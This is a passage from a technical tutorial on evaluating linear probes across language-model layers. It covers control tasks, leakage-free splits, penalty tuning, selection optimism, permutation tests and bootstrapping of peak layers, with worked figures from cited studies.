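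A probe can pass this check even if it fits its training data perfectly. With 800 training examples and 3,584 values per vector, a linear probe can reproduce every random label it trains on. The held-out labels are separate coin tosses, so the probe still gets about half of them right. Hong and Quan compressed each vector to 128 values and trained on about 800 images per fold, so their own probes could not have fitted random labels this way. By Cover's formula, such a probe can fit practically none of the possible random labelings.

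A chance score on random labels therefore shows that the evaluation is sound, not that the probe has avoided overfitting. The most common error it reveals is using held-out labels to prepare the data. Suppose a team picks the 100 of 3,584 activation values that correlate best with the labels across all 1,000 sentences, and only then splits the sentences into training and test sets. If the 3,584 values were independent of one another, a simple probe on the chosen 100 would get nearly 80% of random held-out labels right. A sound evaluation would give about 50%, so the higher score would reveal the mistake.

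The training score on random labels is also worth recording. If a probe reaches 100% on those too, its 100% on the real labels doesn't show that it has found any regularity. If the weight penalty holds the random-label training score down to 65%, a training score of 95% on the real labels means that the probe has found some regularity.

Shuffling the labels misses any problem that depends on related examples having related labels. If two nearly identical sentences are on opposite sides of the train-test split, their real labels may match, but their shuffled labels match only half the time, so the probe loses the advantage of having seen a near copy. Shuffling also removes any link between a word and its label, so a probe that relies on memorised words passes the test. Giving all related sentences the same random label preserves the link, so the test can detect a probe that relies on it.

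### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise words. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly gave each distinct word one of the 45 real tags, in proportion to how common the tags are, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, every "dog" in the training and held-out text counted as an adverb. Because the tags don't depend on grammar, the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. On words that weren't in the training data, it can do no better than guessing.

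A second control applies to the task of finding a word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. It randomly assigned each word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows part-of-speech results, in percent, for probes on the first LSTM layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
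|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP with far fewer hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at real tagging but 21.6 points better at memorising random tags. These accuracies are all on held-out sentences, so comparing training and test scores would not have revealed the difference. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, didn't help the MLP, but shrinking its hidden layer did. When finding syntactic heads, the MLP did slightly better on the control task's random rules (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

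The two probes also made different mistakes. The MLP often labelled proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural proper nouns, while the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" that ELMo had not combined.

They also cut the number of training sentences from 39,832 to 4,000 and 400. For part-of-speech tagging, this made the probes more selective without much loss of accuracy, as they had expected. For finding heads, it significantly lowered accuracy on the real task, so using a smaller training set is a risky way to prevent memorising.

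Part of the gain in selectivity is also automatic. A training set of 400 sentences contains fewer distinct words, so more of the probe's predictions on held-out control labels are guesses, whatever the layer contains. A control task should therefore use the same training sentences as the real task, and selectivity scores from different training sizes are not directly comparable.

#### A different best layer

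Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two LSTM layers and an untrained network that mixed the same word vectors at random. The table gives their part-of-speech results in percent.

| Representation | Linear, real task | Linear, control | Linear, selectivity | MLP, real task | MLP, control | MLP, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
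| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is most accurate at layer 1, by 0.6 points, but most selective at layer 2, by 5.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, and that the probe uses the word's identity to guess its tag. Since many words nearly always have the same part of speech, this could easily account for the 0.6-point lead in accuracy. The control scores show that probes can memorise more at layer 1, but not that the part-of-speech probe did so.

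The result is less consistent for grammatical heads. The paper describes probes on layer 2 as more selective throughout, but in its results the simplest head-finding probe was more selective at layer 1 (6.7) than at layer 2 (6.2).

#### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the reasoning behind selectivity. They argue that probing should estimate mutual information, the number of bits that a representation R reveals about a label T. A probe provides a lower limit:

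I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the representation, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's expected log loss on new examples. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lower limit on the information that the representation carries about the label. A better probe brings this limit closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should therefore use the best probe they can find, however complex. The view also treats learning the task and finding it in the representation as the same thing, so it gives no reason to penalise a probe for memorising words.

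This argument applies only to memorised words that help the probe with new sentences. Fitting noise is still a fault, because it raises the held-out loss and makes the estimate worse.

Pimentel and colleagues compare a model's vectors with vectors that depend only on the word, and measure how many bits of information the context adds, instead of using control tasks. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate than the word-only vectors in five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations, they did so in all 11, but by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative probing task, because knowing the word is usually enough to predict its part of speech.

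Mutual information has a serious drawback for layer profiles, since no layer can contain more information about the labels than the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. A layer profile measures that ease for a particular probe and training size. If the labels are easy to extract from a layer only because the probe can recognise familiar words there, anyone studying where the model represents grammar needs to know that. The objection is stronger when selectivity is used to measure how much information a layer contains.

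Control accuracy also depends on the representation, although Hewitt and Liang intended control tasks to be learnable only by the probe itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. With random weights, control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for an MLP and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe. The score thus reflects both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily it can identify words in the representation. Random weights don't always make words harder to identify, since the untrained network in the ELMo comparison had higher control accuracy than ELMo.

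The dependence of control accuracy on the representation matters little when comparing probes on one layer, because they all read the same vectors. When comparing layers, it is useful because it shows where word identity is easy to read, but subtracting control accuracy from real accuracy to get selectivity can hide this. ELMo's layer 2 is more selective than layer 1 only because its control accuracy is lower, since its accuracy on the real task is also lower. A researcher who plotted only selectivity could mistake a layer where word identity is harder to read for one that represents grammar well. It is better to plot real accuracy and control accuracy as separate curves over the layers.

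Control tasks in this form also need a label for every word. If a dataset has only one label per sentence, such as true or false, the random labels must be attached to something else that recurs across sentences. If the sentences are about cities, the experimenter can give each city a random label and see at which layers a probe can memorise the labels.

### Splits that keep related sentences together

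A control task measures how much a probe could memorise, while a stricter split stops memorisation from raising its test accuracy. The experimenter puts all sentences that share a feature, such as a subject, a template or a minimal pair, on the same side of the split. In tagging tasks, the experimenter can't hold out every word, because words like "the" appear in nearly every sentence, but can still hold out a set of nouns and verbs and report accuracy on those separately.

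In an invented dataset, all sentences on a topic have the same label. A probe at an early layer learns no general rule, but it can recognise a topic from its training data 90% of the time and otherwise performs at chance. A probe at a middle layer learns a rule that is right 85% of the time on any topic.

| Test sentences with a topic from the training set | Early layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
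| None | 50% | 85% |
| Half | 73% | 85% |
| All | 95% | 85% |

A random split of a dataset with many sentences per topic gives results like the bottom row, where the early layer looks best. A split by topic gives the top row. The early layer scores best once about 78% of the test sentences have a familiar topic. With a random split, adding training sentences raises that percentage, so the peak can move to an earlier layer. Zhang and Bowman usually found the opposite when the peak moved in their LSTMs. A peak that moves towards the input with more data is therefore a reason to check the split.

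The example assumes that words or topics are easier to recognise in early layers. The ELMo control scores fit this, but they cover only two layers of an older network.

Leakage can also lower the scores. Gao and colleagues split CounterFact, a dataset of true and false factual statements, once at random and once by subject, so that no subject appeared on both sides. Averaged over six models, their probe's accuracy at the best layer rose from 84.3% with the random split to 85.8% with the split by subject, and its average over all layers rose from 75.4% to 79.4%, even though the stricter split might be expected to be harder.

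A likely reason is that the dataset contains both true and false statements about the same subject. If the true statement is in the training set and the false one is in the test set, a probe that associates the subject with "true" gets the test statement wrong. Splitting by subject prevents this error. It also changed the shape of the profile, because the average layer gained 4.0 points and the best layer only 1.5. The experiment doesn't show whether early layers gained the most.

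The choice of split also changed how far Gao and colleagues' linear probe led a nonlinear method called xRFM. The lead was 1.94 points at the best layer with the random split, but 0.01 points with the split by subject (95% confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.61).

Stratified folds, which many experiments use, give every fold the same proportion of each label but can still put related examples in different folds. Lee and colleagues used stratified folds on 4,135 TruthfulQA answers. The dataset has 817 questions, so there were about five answers per question, and answers to the same question could end up in both the training and test sets. Because some of those answers are true and others false, this could raise or lower the scores.

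Even a well-grouped split tests a probe only on new examples of the same kind. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.943 on answers supplied with the dataset. They then took the direction from the average factual answer to the average hallucinated one and applied it to answers the model had written itself. The AUROC was 0.477, about the same as guessing. Anyone who wants to use a probe to monitor a model's own answers has to test the probe on such answers.

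### Regularisation tuned for each layer

If these checks show that a probe is fitting noise, the first remedy is to tune its weight penalty. Gao and colleagues did this separately for every layer. They rescaled the activations using the training set, tried 100 penalty strengths, and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, choosing the stronger penalty if there was a tie. They then retrained the probe on the training and validation sets together, reducing the penalty added to the average loss in proportion to the larger number of examples.

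Tuning the penalty raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average over all layers and by 3.1 points at the best layer, compared with a fixed penalty equivalent to C = 1, the software setting described earlier. The gain depended heavily on the task. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tuning raised best-layer accuracy from 69.1% to 75.2% on a hate-speech dataset, but only from 99.3% to 99.4% on statements about cities.

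A single penalty for all layers can change the layer profile. Lee and colleagues compared C = 1 with a penalty 1,000 times as strong, C = 0.001, on three instruction-tuned models. These are the average AUROC scores:

| Dataset | Last layer, C = 1 | Last layer, C = 0.001 | Best layer, C = 1 | Best layer, C = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.888 | 0.915 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| HaluEval | 0.901 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.965 |
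| FaithDial | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.954 |
| Average | 0.889 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.957 |

On all three datasets, the stronger penalty helped the last layer more than the best layer. The average gap between them shrank from 0.046 to 0.036, so about a fifth of the apparent drop from the best layer to the last came from the penalty setting. The best layer still came out ahead, but a change of that size could easily reverse the order of two neighbouring layers.

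Rescaling the activations doesn't make one penalty strength suit every layer. It stops the penalty from favouring layers with large activations, but some layers can still contain more noisy directions than others and need a stronger penalty. The right strength also depends on the number of training sentences, because extra sentences average out some of the noise. Keeping C fixed already weakens the penalty as sentences are added, but perhaps too quickly for one layer and too slowly for another. Each layer therefore needs its own search for the penalty strength at each training size. If the best value is the strongest or weakest one tried, the range is too narrow.

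With few sentences, the search for the best penalty becomes unreliable. Gao and colleagues reserved 16% of their data for validation, which would be 16 sentences in a dataset of 100. Accuracy could then take only 17 values, so many of the 100 penalties would tie. Cross-validation makes better use of the data, and log loss produces fewer ties than accuracy.

Gao and colleagues also measured how much the probe's direction changed when they retrained it without a random 20% of the training examples. They did this 20 times and calculated the cosine similarity between the resulting weight vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The median over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one.

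This gives a rough measure of how much noise a probe has fitted. Suppose the part of the weight vector that lies along the true direction has length a, and the rest is noise with length s. For two probes trained on separate samples:

cosine similarity ≈ a²/(a² + s²)

A similarity of 0.90 would then mean that noise makes up about 10% of the squared length. The true share in this experiment is probably higher, because any two of the reduced training sets shared most of their examples. High stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Taking the difference between the two class averages gave more stable directions on average than the tuned probe, but its accuracy over all layers was 7.2 points lower.

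### Low-rank probes for small training sets

Restricting the probe to a handful of directions can help when there are very few training sentences. Lee and colleagues used partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), which finds the directions in the activations that vary most closely with the label. The first direction is the line between the two class averages. A logistic regression then uses only the positions along those directions.

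With up to 200 labels, PLS-DA with three directions did better than a regularised probe on the full vector. From 500 labels onwards, the full-vector probe did better. With all the data, PLS-DA reached an average AUROC of 0.910 with two directions and 0.941 with five, compared with 0.952 for the full-vector probe. This fits the earlier account of weak directions, which help a probe only when it has enough labels to use them.

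The full-width probe began to perform best when the number of labels was only about 5 to 14% of the hidden width, far fewer than the number at which random labels stop being separable. Having fewer sentences than weights is therefore not enough reason to avoid a full-width probe if its penalty is well tuned.

A low-rank probe can still overfit. PLS-DA uses the labels to choose its directions, so even three directions can fit a small training set much better than three chosen in advance. The experimenter has to choose the directions again within each training fold, because choosing them on the whole dataset would leak the held-out labels.

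Changing the type of probe as the dataset grows also makes layer profiles hard to compare. If a team uses PLS-DA with 200 sentences and a full-width probe with 500, a shift in the peak could come from the larger number of sentences or from the different probe. Training both probes at both sizes would separate the two effects without extra labels.

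## How to name a peak layer and state its uncertainty

Even a well-tuned probe would score slightly differently on every new test set. The peak is the highest of a dozen or more such scores, one per layer, so part of its height is usually luck, and its position can be luck as well.

### Comparing two layers

Suppose a probe labels 90% of 1,000 test items correctly. If the items are independent, the standard error of that accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. Two layers measured on separate test sets of this size would have to differ by about 2.6 points for the difference to be distinguishable from sampling noise.

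Layers normally share a test set, which makes the comparison more precise, just as sharing training subsets does. The difference then depends only on the items that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If b items are right only at the first layer and c only at the second, out of N:

difference = (b − c)/N

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N

If two layers disagree on 40 of the 1,000 test items, split 22 to 18, the difference is 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.63. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 1.34. The difference is smaller than either standard error, so the experiment hasn't shown which layer is better. With 40 disagreements, a layer would need a split of at least 27 to 13, a lead of 1.4 points, to pass McNemar's test at the 5% level. If the layers kept disagreeing at the same rate, a lead of 0.4 points would reach 1.96 standard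 errors with about 9,600 test items.

AUROC has no such simple count, but the experimenter can resample the test items many times and compute the difference in AUROC between the layers each time. The resampling has to keep related items together, such as the two halves of a minimal pair.

### The best of 32 scores

Suppose that none of a model's 32 layers contains any information about the feature, and that the test set has 100 items in two equal classes. Each layer's accuracy then averages 0.50, with a standard error of 0.05. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 0.50 + 2.07 × 0.05, or about 0.60. A layer picked in advance would score 0.61 or more 1.8% of the time, while the best of 32 independent layers would do so 43% of the time.

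The size of the test set affects the best score more than the number of layers does. Going from 12 layers to 80 raises the best score's average overestimate from 1.63 standard errors to 2.43. With 32 layers, the expected best score falls from 0.60 to 0.53 when the test set grows from 100 items to 1,000.

Real layers give a smaller excess because their scores are correlated. Each layer adds to the vector from the layer before, so probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes. A test set that happens to be easy therefore raises the scores of all layers, and 32 layers give fewer than 32 independent chances at a high score. If the scores of every pair of layers had the same correlation ρ, the expected excess would be multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, the expected best score would be 0.55.

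*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) contains an example of this effect. Probes were trained on every second layer of four language models to classify answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect. The questions came in four writing styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. With shuffled training labels, the mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.557 over the 16 combinations of model and style and reached 0.622 in one of them.

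A best-layer score of 0.60 is therefore weak evidence in such an experiment, even though it looks well above chance. Test noise may not be the only cause of a score like this. A probe trained on shuffled labels can partly match the real distinction by accident, which moves its score away from 0.5 no matter how large the test set is.

### How much test-set selection has raised peaks

Most peaks are well above chance, and the main worry for these is selection optimism, the amount by which a score is too high because the experimenter chose the layer using the same data that produced the score. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured something close to this in models that process EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They probed six models on three datasets, with both trained and random weights, for a total of 36 layer profiles. For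 each profile, they compared the highest test score of any layer with the test score of the layer that did best on validation data. The highest test score exceeded the other by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

Averages by dataset, calculated from their results, show where most of this came from. In APAVA, the probes recognise Alzheimer's disease, while in BCI IV 2a and the third dataset they predict which movement a person is imagining. Scores are accuracy for BCI IV 2a and AUROC for the other two.

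| Dataset | Test recordings | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA | 159 | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| BCI IV 2a | 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019 | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The 159 test recordings in APAVA are five-second windows from only four people, so they are far from independent.

These figures can't be negative, because no layer can beat the highest test score. They also combine two effects. The highest test score is partly luck, and the layer chosen using validation data may really be worse. On APAVA, the validation set was as small as the test set and came from different people, so the second effect could be large.

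In 9 of the 36 profiles, an intermediate layer beat the output layer when it was chosen on test data, but the layer chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output layer. Jeon and colleagues call the intermediate peaks in these nine profiles an artefact. Five of the nine are on APAVA, where a better intermediate layer may instead exist but the validation set was too small to find it. In either case, the nine profiles don't support the claim that an intermediate layer is best. In 11 other profiles, the intermediate layer still beat the output layer when chosen on validation data.

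Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller overestimate in *Character Information in Language Models*. They trained probes to recover facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, at 12 layers in each of 16 language models. Choosing the layer on the same data used to score the probes raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

The test data probably explains at least part of the difference. Each spelling task had about 800 examples, and cross-validation used all of them for testing. Each fold held out a random group of words, and these groups differ from each other far less than people's brains do. The published figures are also averages over the 16 models, so they don't show the worst single case. On the two larger EEG datasets, the average excess was 0.011 and 0.016, within the range for spelling. The number of candidate layers doesn't explain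 the difference, since one of the EEG models also had 12 probed stages.

The spelling figures may also be slightly too low. Acharya and colleagues chose the layer for each test fold by its accuracy on the other two folds, but the probes that produced those accuracies had trained partly on the test fold. They acknowledge that their selection was not fully nested.

The peak's position can be unreliable even when optimism is low. If two layers are equally good and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.63 points, taking the better score overstates accuracy by only 0.25 points on average, but each layer is equally likely to score higher.

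### Choosing the layer on separate data

With enough labels, the experimenter can avoid an optimistic estimate of the peak layer's score by choosing the layer on a single validation set. The report should still include the test curve over all layers, but the experimenter shouldn't use it to choose a different peak.

Adding candidates cannot lower the best validation score, so separate test data is also needed to show whether they helped. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) selected among types of probe on 113 datasets by validation AUROC. They then added probes that read the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a small number of active features. The new probes were selected on 14 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly.

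With few labels, nested cross-validation makes better use of the data. For five outer folds, it works like this:

1. Set one outer fold aside for testing.
2. Split the other four-fifths into inner folds, and use cross-validation on them to score every layer.
3. Pick the best layer, retrain its probe on the whole four-fifths, and score it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the five scores.

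The experimenter also has to tune penalty strengths and rescale activations inside these loops. The chosen layer may differ between outer folds, so the average describes the whole procedure of choosing a layer and training a probe on it. A list of the five chosen layers is also informative. If they are 8, 14, 9, 15 and 8, for example, the data doesn't determine the peak.

When learning curves cross, nesting favours layers where probes learn fast, because the inner probes train on fewer sentences than the final one. In the earlier example, layer B overtakes layer A at 7,100 labels. With 10,000 labels and five folds at both levels, the inner probes train on 6,400 and would usually favour layer A, but the final probe trains on 8,000, where layer B is better. Using ten inner folds raises the inner size to 7,200, which halves the gap and puts the inner probes just past the crossover.

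### A permutation test for the highest score

To find out whether a probe can read the feature from any layer, the experimenter needs to know how high the best layer would score by chance. Random-label controls run separately on each layer don't directly give this maximum over layers. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes a suitable test in work on detecting whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training.

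The experimenter first records T, the best score over all layers with the real labels. The next step is to shuffle the labels, retrain and score the probes at every layer with the same shuffled labels, and keep only the highest score. After B shuffles, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of shuffled maxima at least as high as T)/(1 + B)

Each shuffle has to be the same for all layers, to preserve the correlation between their scores. The test then corrects for the number of layers automatically, and corrects less when the layers are nearly identical. For 32 independent layers and 100 test items, the best layer would need an accuracy of about 0.66 to pass at the 5% level. In a dataset of minimal pairs, the shuffle should swap labels within pairs, so that each pair keeps one label of each kind.

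Retraining thousands of probes sounds expensive, but Braun avoids most of the work by using ridge regression, a linear probe that minimises squared error plus a weight penalty. For fixed folds and a fixed penalty, its held-out predictions at layer ℓ are:

u = Π y

Here y is the list of labels, coded as 1 and −1, and Π is a matrix that depends only on the activations at that layer. The experimenter computes Π once per layer, and each shuffle then needs only one multiplication. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 24 layers and 2,000 items would take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression has no such shortcut, so its probes must be refit for every shuffle.

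Braun's version subtracts the accuracy of a control classifier that uses mainly surface features of the text, but Braun drops that statistic after testing it. In simulations with no real effect, the false alarm rate rose from 3% to 99% as the control's input grew from 96 to 1,200 values. The larger control had more weights to fit and therefore scored worse, which made the layers look better by comparison. A test on the layers' own maximum avoids this problem because it doesn't subtract a control's accuracy. The same problem can arise when researchers try to show that a layer beats a word-based classifier by subtracting one accuracy from the other.

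A significant result means that a probe can read the feature from at least one layer. It doesn't show that the highest-scoring layer is better than its neighbours, which requires testing the paired differences. Comparing the best of 32 layers with each of the other 31 requires a stricter threshold than a single comparison. The Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.16 standard errors. If the standard error of the difference is 0.63 points, the best layer has to lead by 2.0 points.

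### Bootstrapping the peak

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets, with replacement, from the original. To apply it to a peak layer, the experimenter resamples the training and test sentences separately, retrains the probes at all layers, and records which layer scores best. A few hundred rounds give a distribution of peak layers. For example, layer 9 might score best in 38% of rounds, and one of layers 7 to 10 in 90%. The training and test sentences are resampled separately because resampling before the split would put copies of the same sentence in both sets.

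Many experimenters skip the retraining and resample only the test items. This measures how the same probes' scores would vary across test sets. It leaves out variation from the training sentences, the random seed and the choice of penalty, all of which could have produced different probes. If the difference between two layers has a standard error of 0.63 points from test sampling and 0.80 points from retraining on fresh sentences, and the two sources are independent, the combined standard error is √(0.63² + 0.80²), or 1.02 points.

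Braun compared the two approaches in simulations with no real effect, where a test at the 5% level should give a false alarm at most 5% of the time. A bootstrap that kept the fitted probe fixed gave false alarms in 3.0 to 8.7% of cases, depending on the setting. The permutation test, which refits the probe, gave false alarms in 2.0 to 2.5% of cases.

The same problem arises whenever a test treats an estimated quantity as known. On real models, Braun found one result with p = 0.0075, using a baseline estimated from a random split of the reference questions. When Braun included the variation between splits, p rose to 0.0745.

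Refitting alone may shift the peak, because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct sentences, so the probes learn from less varied data than the original ones did. The bootstrap can also be unreliable when two layers are nearly tied, because a tiny change in score can move the peak by several layers. Showing the whole distribution of peaks, along with the profile's standard errors, is better than relying on the ends of an interval.

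Published intervals for positions in a network can be very wide. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, divided each of eight models into three segments and used 1,000 bootstrap resamples to place the two boundaries. The boundaries are the layers where a combined measure of change is highest, based on the similarity of adjacent layers' activations, probe scores and attention patterns. They are not probe peaks, but finding them also requires locating the top of a noisy curve.

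| Model | Layers | First boundary | 95% interval | Second boundary | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 10 | 2–24 | 23 | 8–30 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 28 | 3–62 | 55 | 16–76 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 32 | 2 | 3–23 | 12 | 9–30 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 40 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 6–8 |

The interval for the first boundary covers more than two-thirds of the network in Llama-2-7B, but just layer 2 in Qwen1.5-14B. Only Qwen1.5-14B met the paper's standard for stability, which required both intervals to be narrower than five layers.

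Zhang and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to gradual transitions in the models rather than a fault in the method. If they are right, "layer 10" is still a poor description, because a gradual transition has no precise location. Two estimates in the table, the first boundary in Qwen1.5-7B and the second in Qwen1.5-14B, lie outside their own intervals. Resampling must have shifted those boundaries in one direction, so their intervals are not simple margins of error around the estimates. Even the zero-width interval covers only the kinds of variation that the resampling included.

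### Ties and scores near the ceiling

When several layers tie for the highest score, the reported peak depends on how the software breaks ties. Many programs return the first maximum, which makes the peak look early. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example from small transformers that track bracket nesting depth, where probes were already at ceiling at the first layer. The choice of layer for any later experiment at "the best layer" would then depend on the tie-break.

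When the validation set is small, several layers can tie for the best score even if all of them are poor. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on as few as two examples. If a validation set has two examples of each class, a probe that ranks them at random gets a perfect AUROC one time in six. Among 32 independent layers at chance, about five would get a perfect AUROC. With only four examples, even log loss would break these ties largely at random, so it is safer to repeat the split many times and average the results.

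Near-ties between layers can change a paper's other conclusions. Jeon and colleagues measured how much training improved one of the EEG models on APAVA by comparing its best layer, chosen on validation data, with the best layer of an untrained copy. The improvement was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another because validation scores were almost equal and the runs selected different layers.

A fixed rule at least makes the choice of peak layer repeatable. An invented profile for a 12-layer model shows how much that choice depends on the rule. Accuracies are in percent, for two equal classes and 1,000 test items.

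| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.0 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 87.4 |

Choosing the layer with the highest score gives layer 9. Another rule is to choose the shallowest layer within 0.5 points of the best score, which gives layer 7. This makes sense for a detector, since a shallower layer gives its result sooner. But 0.5 points is less than one standard error of a paired difference in this example, so the rule might well lead to layer 6 or 8 on a new test set. Basing the tolerance on the measured standard error would adapt it to the size of the test set.

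A third option is the saturation layer, the first to reach 95% of the peak score. In the example, the threshold is 85.5% and the saturation layer is 5. This rule can fail for weak features because it ignores chance. If the peak were 52%, the threshold would be 49.4%, which is below chance, and a layer with no information about the feature could pass. Applying the 95% to the gain over chance avoids the problem. In the example, this raises the threshold to 88% and the saturation layer becomes 6.

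The saturation layer is often easier to locate than the peak because it lies where the curve is still rising. The uncertainty of a layer's position is roughly the uncertainty of the score divided by the slope of the curve. If the score has a standard error of 0.6 points, the position is uncertain by about 0.2 layers where the curve rises by 3 points per layer, and by about 6 layers on a plateau where it changes by 0.1 points per layer. Saturation layers are therefore better than peaks for comparing where two features emerge, although they can also move with training size.

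If accuracy is close to 100% at most layers, the probe's margin is another way to compare them. Reblitz-Richardson proposes a different measure for saturated probes, called fragility. A simple test of how fragile a layer's readout is would be to add random noise to the held-out activations and record how much noise lowers accuracy to, say, 75%. The noise has to be proportional to the size of the activations at each layer, since these often grow with depth. A layer that tolerates more noise separates the classes more widely, but noise tolerance is a different property from accuracy, so its peak needs its own error estimate.

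### Reporting a band of layers

Most experiments can identify the peak only as a band containing every layer that the data can't distinguish from the best. In the invented profile, suppose each layer's difference from layer 9 has a standard error of 0.63 points. With the correction for 11 comparisons, the threshold is 2.84 standard errors, or 1.8 points, so the band runs from layer 6 to layer 11. A paper could report: "With 1,600 training and 1,000 test sentences, accuracy was highest at layer 9 (90.0%), and layers 6 to 11 were not distinguishable from it." In practice, each comparison needs its own standard error, because predictions usually differ on more items between distant layers than between neighbouring ones.

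Mishra and colleagues counted the layers whose confidence intervals overlapped the best layer's. The median count was eight, roughly half of the layers they probed. Overlap is a lenient criterion because it ignores the pairing between layers, so using paired differences would probably have left fewer layers indistinguishable from the best.

Layers in the same band may differ in how well their probes transfer to other kinds of input. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on questions in textbook style and measured how much AUROC fell on the other three styles. The average drop was 0.095 when they chose the best layer separately for each style, 0.080 when they used one layer per model, chosen for its average over all four styles, and 0.160 when they chose the layer on textbook questions alone. A team that expects varied inputs should therefore pick a layer from the band using validation examples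 of each kind.

Naming a single layer is justified if the experimenter chose it before looking at the results, for example because an earlier study on other data had identified it. Kantamneni and colleagues came close to this. They used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for all 113 datasets after finding that ordinary probes did best there overall. Because they chose one layer for so many datasets, luck in any one of them would have had little effect on the choice.

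Someone building a detector can use the layer with the best validation score, as long as they report performance on fresh test data. This choice doesn't imply that the layer is special. Choosing where to change the model's behaviour is a separate problem. In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, probes detected the feature best several layers after the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage.

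The claim that a feature peaks at a single layer needs the most support. That layer should score highest on validation data, keep its lead in paired comparisons on the test set after correction for the number of layers, and score highest in most bootstrap rounds with refitted probes. Its lead should also have stopped shrinking at the largest training sizes. If the layer fails any of these tests, the paper should name the band of layers instead.

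## Whether a layer profile is a property of the model

A model with fixed weights can produce different layer profiles if the test sentences, the probe or the score changes, although researchers often treat the profile as a property of the model, like its number of layers. On a stricter view, a profile belongs to the model, probe, data and measure together. A middle position is that each layer has a fixed error floor for a given type of probe, which experiments estimate with varying accuracy. The evidence fits this position best, as long as each floor refers to a particular kind of text.

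### The BERT pipeline

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) makes the best-known claim that a layer profile is a property of the model. Older language software often worked as a pipeline that tagged parts of speech, then parsed the grammar, then identified who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally identified which phrases referred to the same thing (coreference). The paper probed the 24-layer BERT-large on eight tasks and concluded that the model's layers follow the same order.

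Their probes did not read one layer at a time. Each read a weighted mix of all layers:

h = γ Σ s_ℓ h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation vector at layer ℓ, the weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the result. The probe learns the weights along with its other parameters. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ s_ℓ

A second measure, the expected layer, uses a series of probes. One reads only layer 0, the next reads layers 0 and 1, and so on. If Δ_ℓ is the gain in score from adding layer ℓ, then:

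expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

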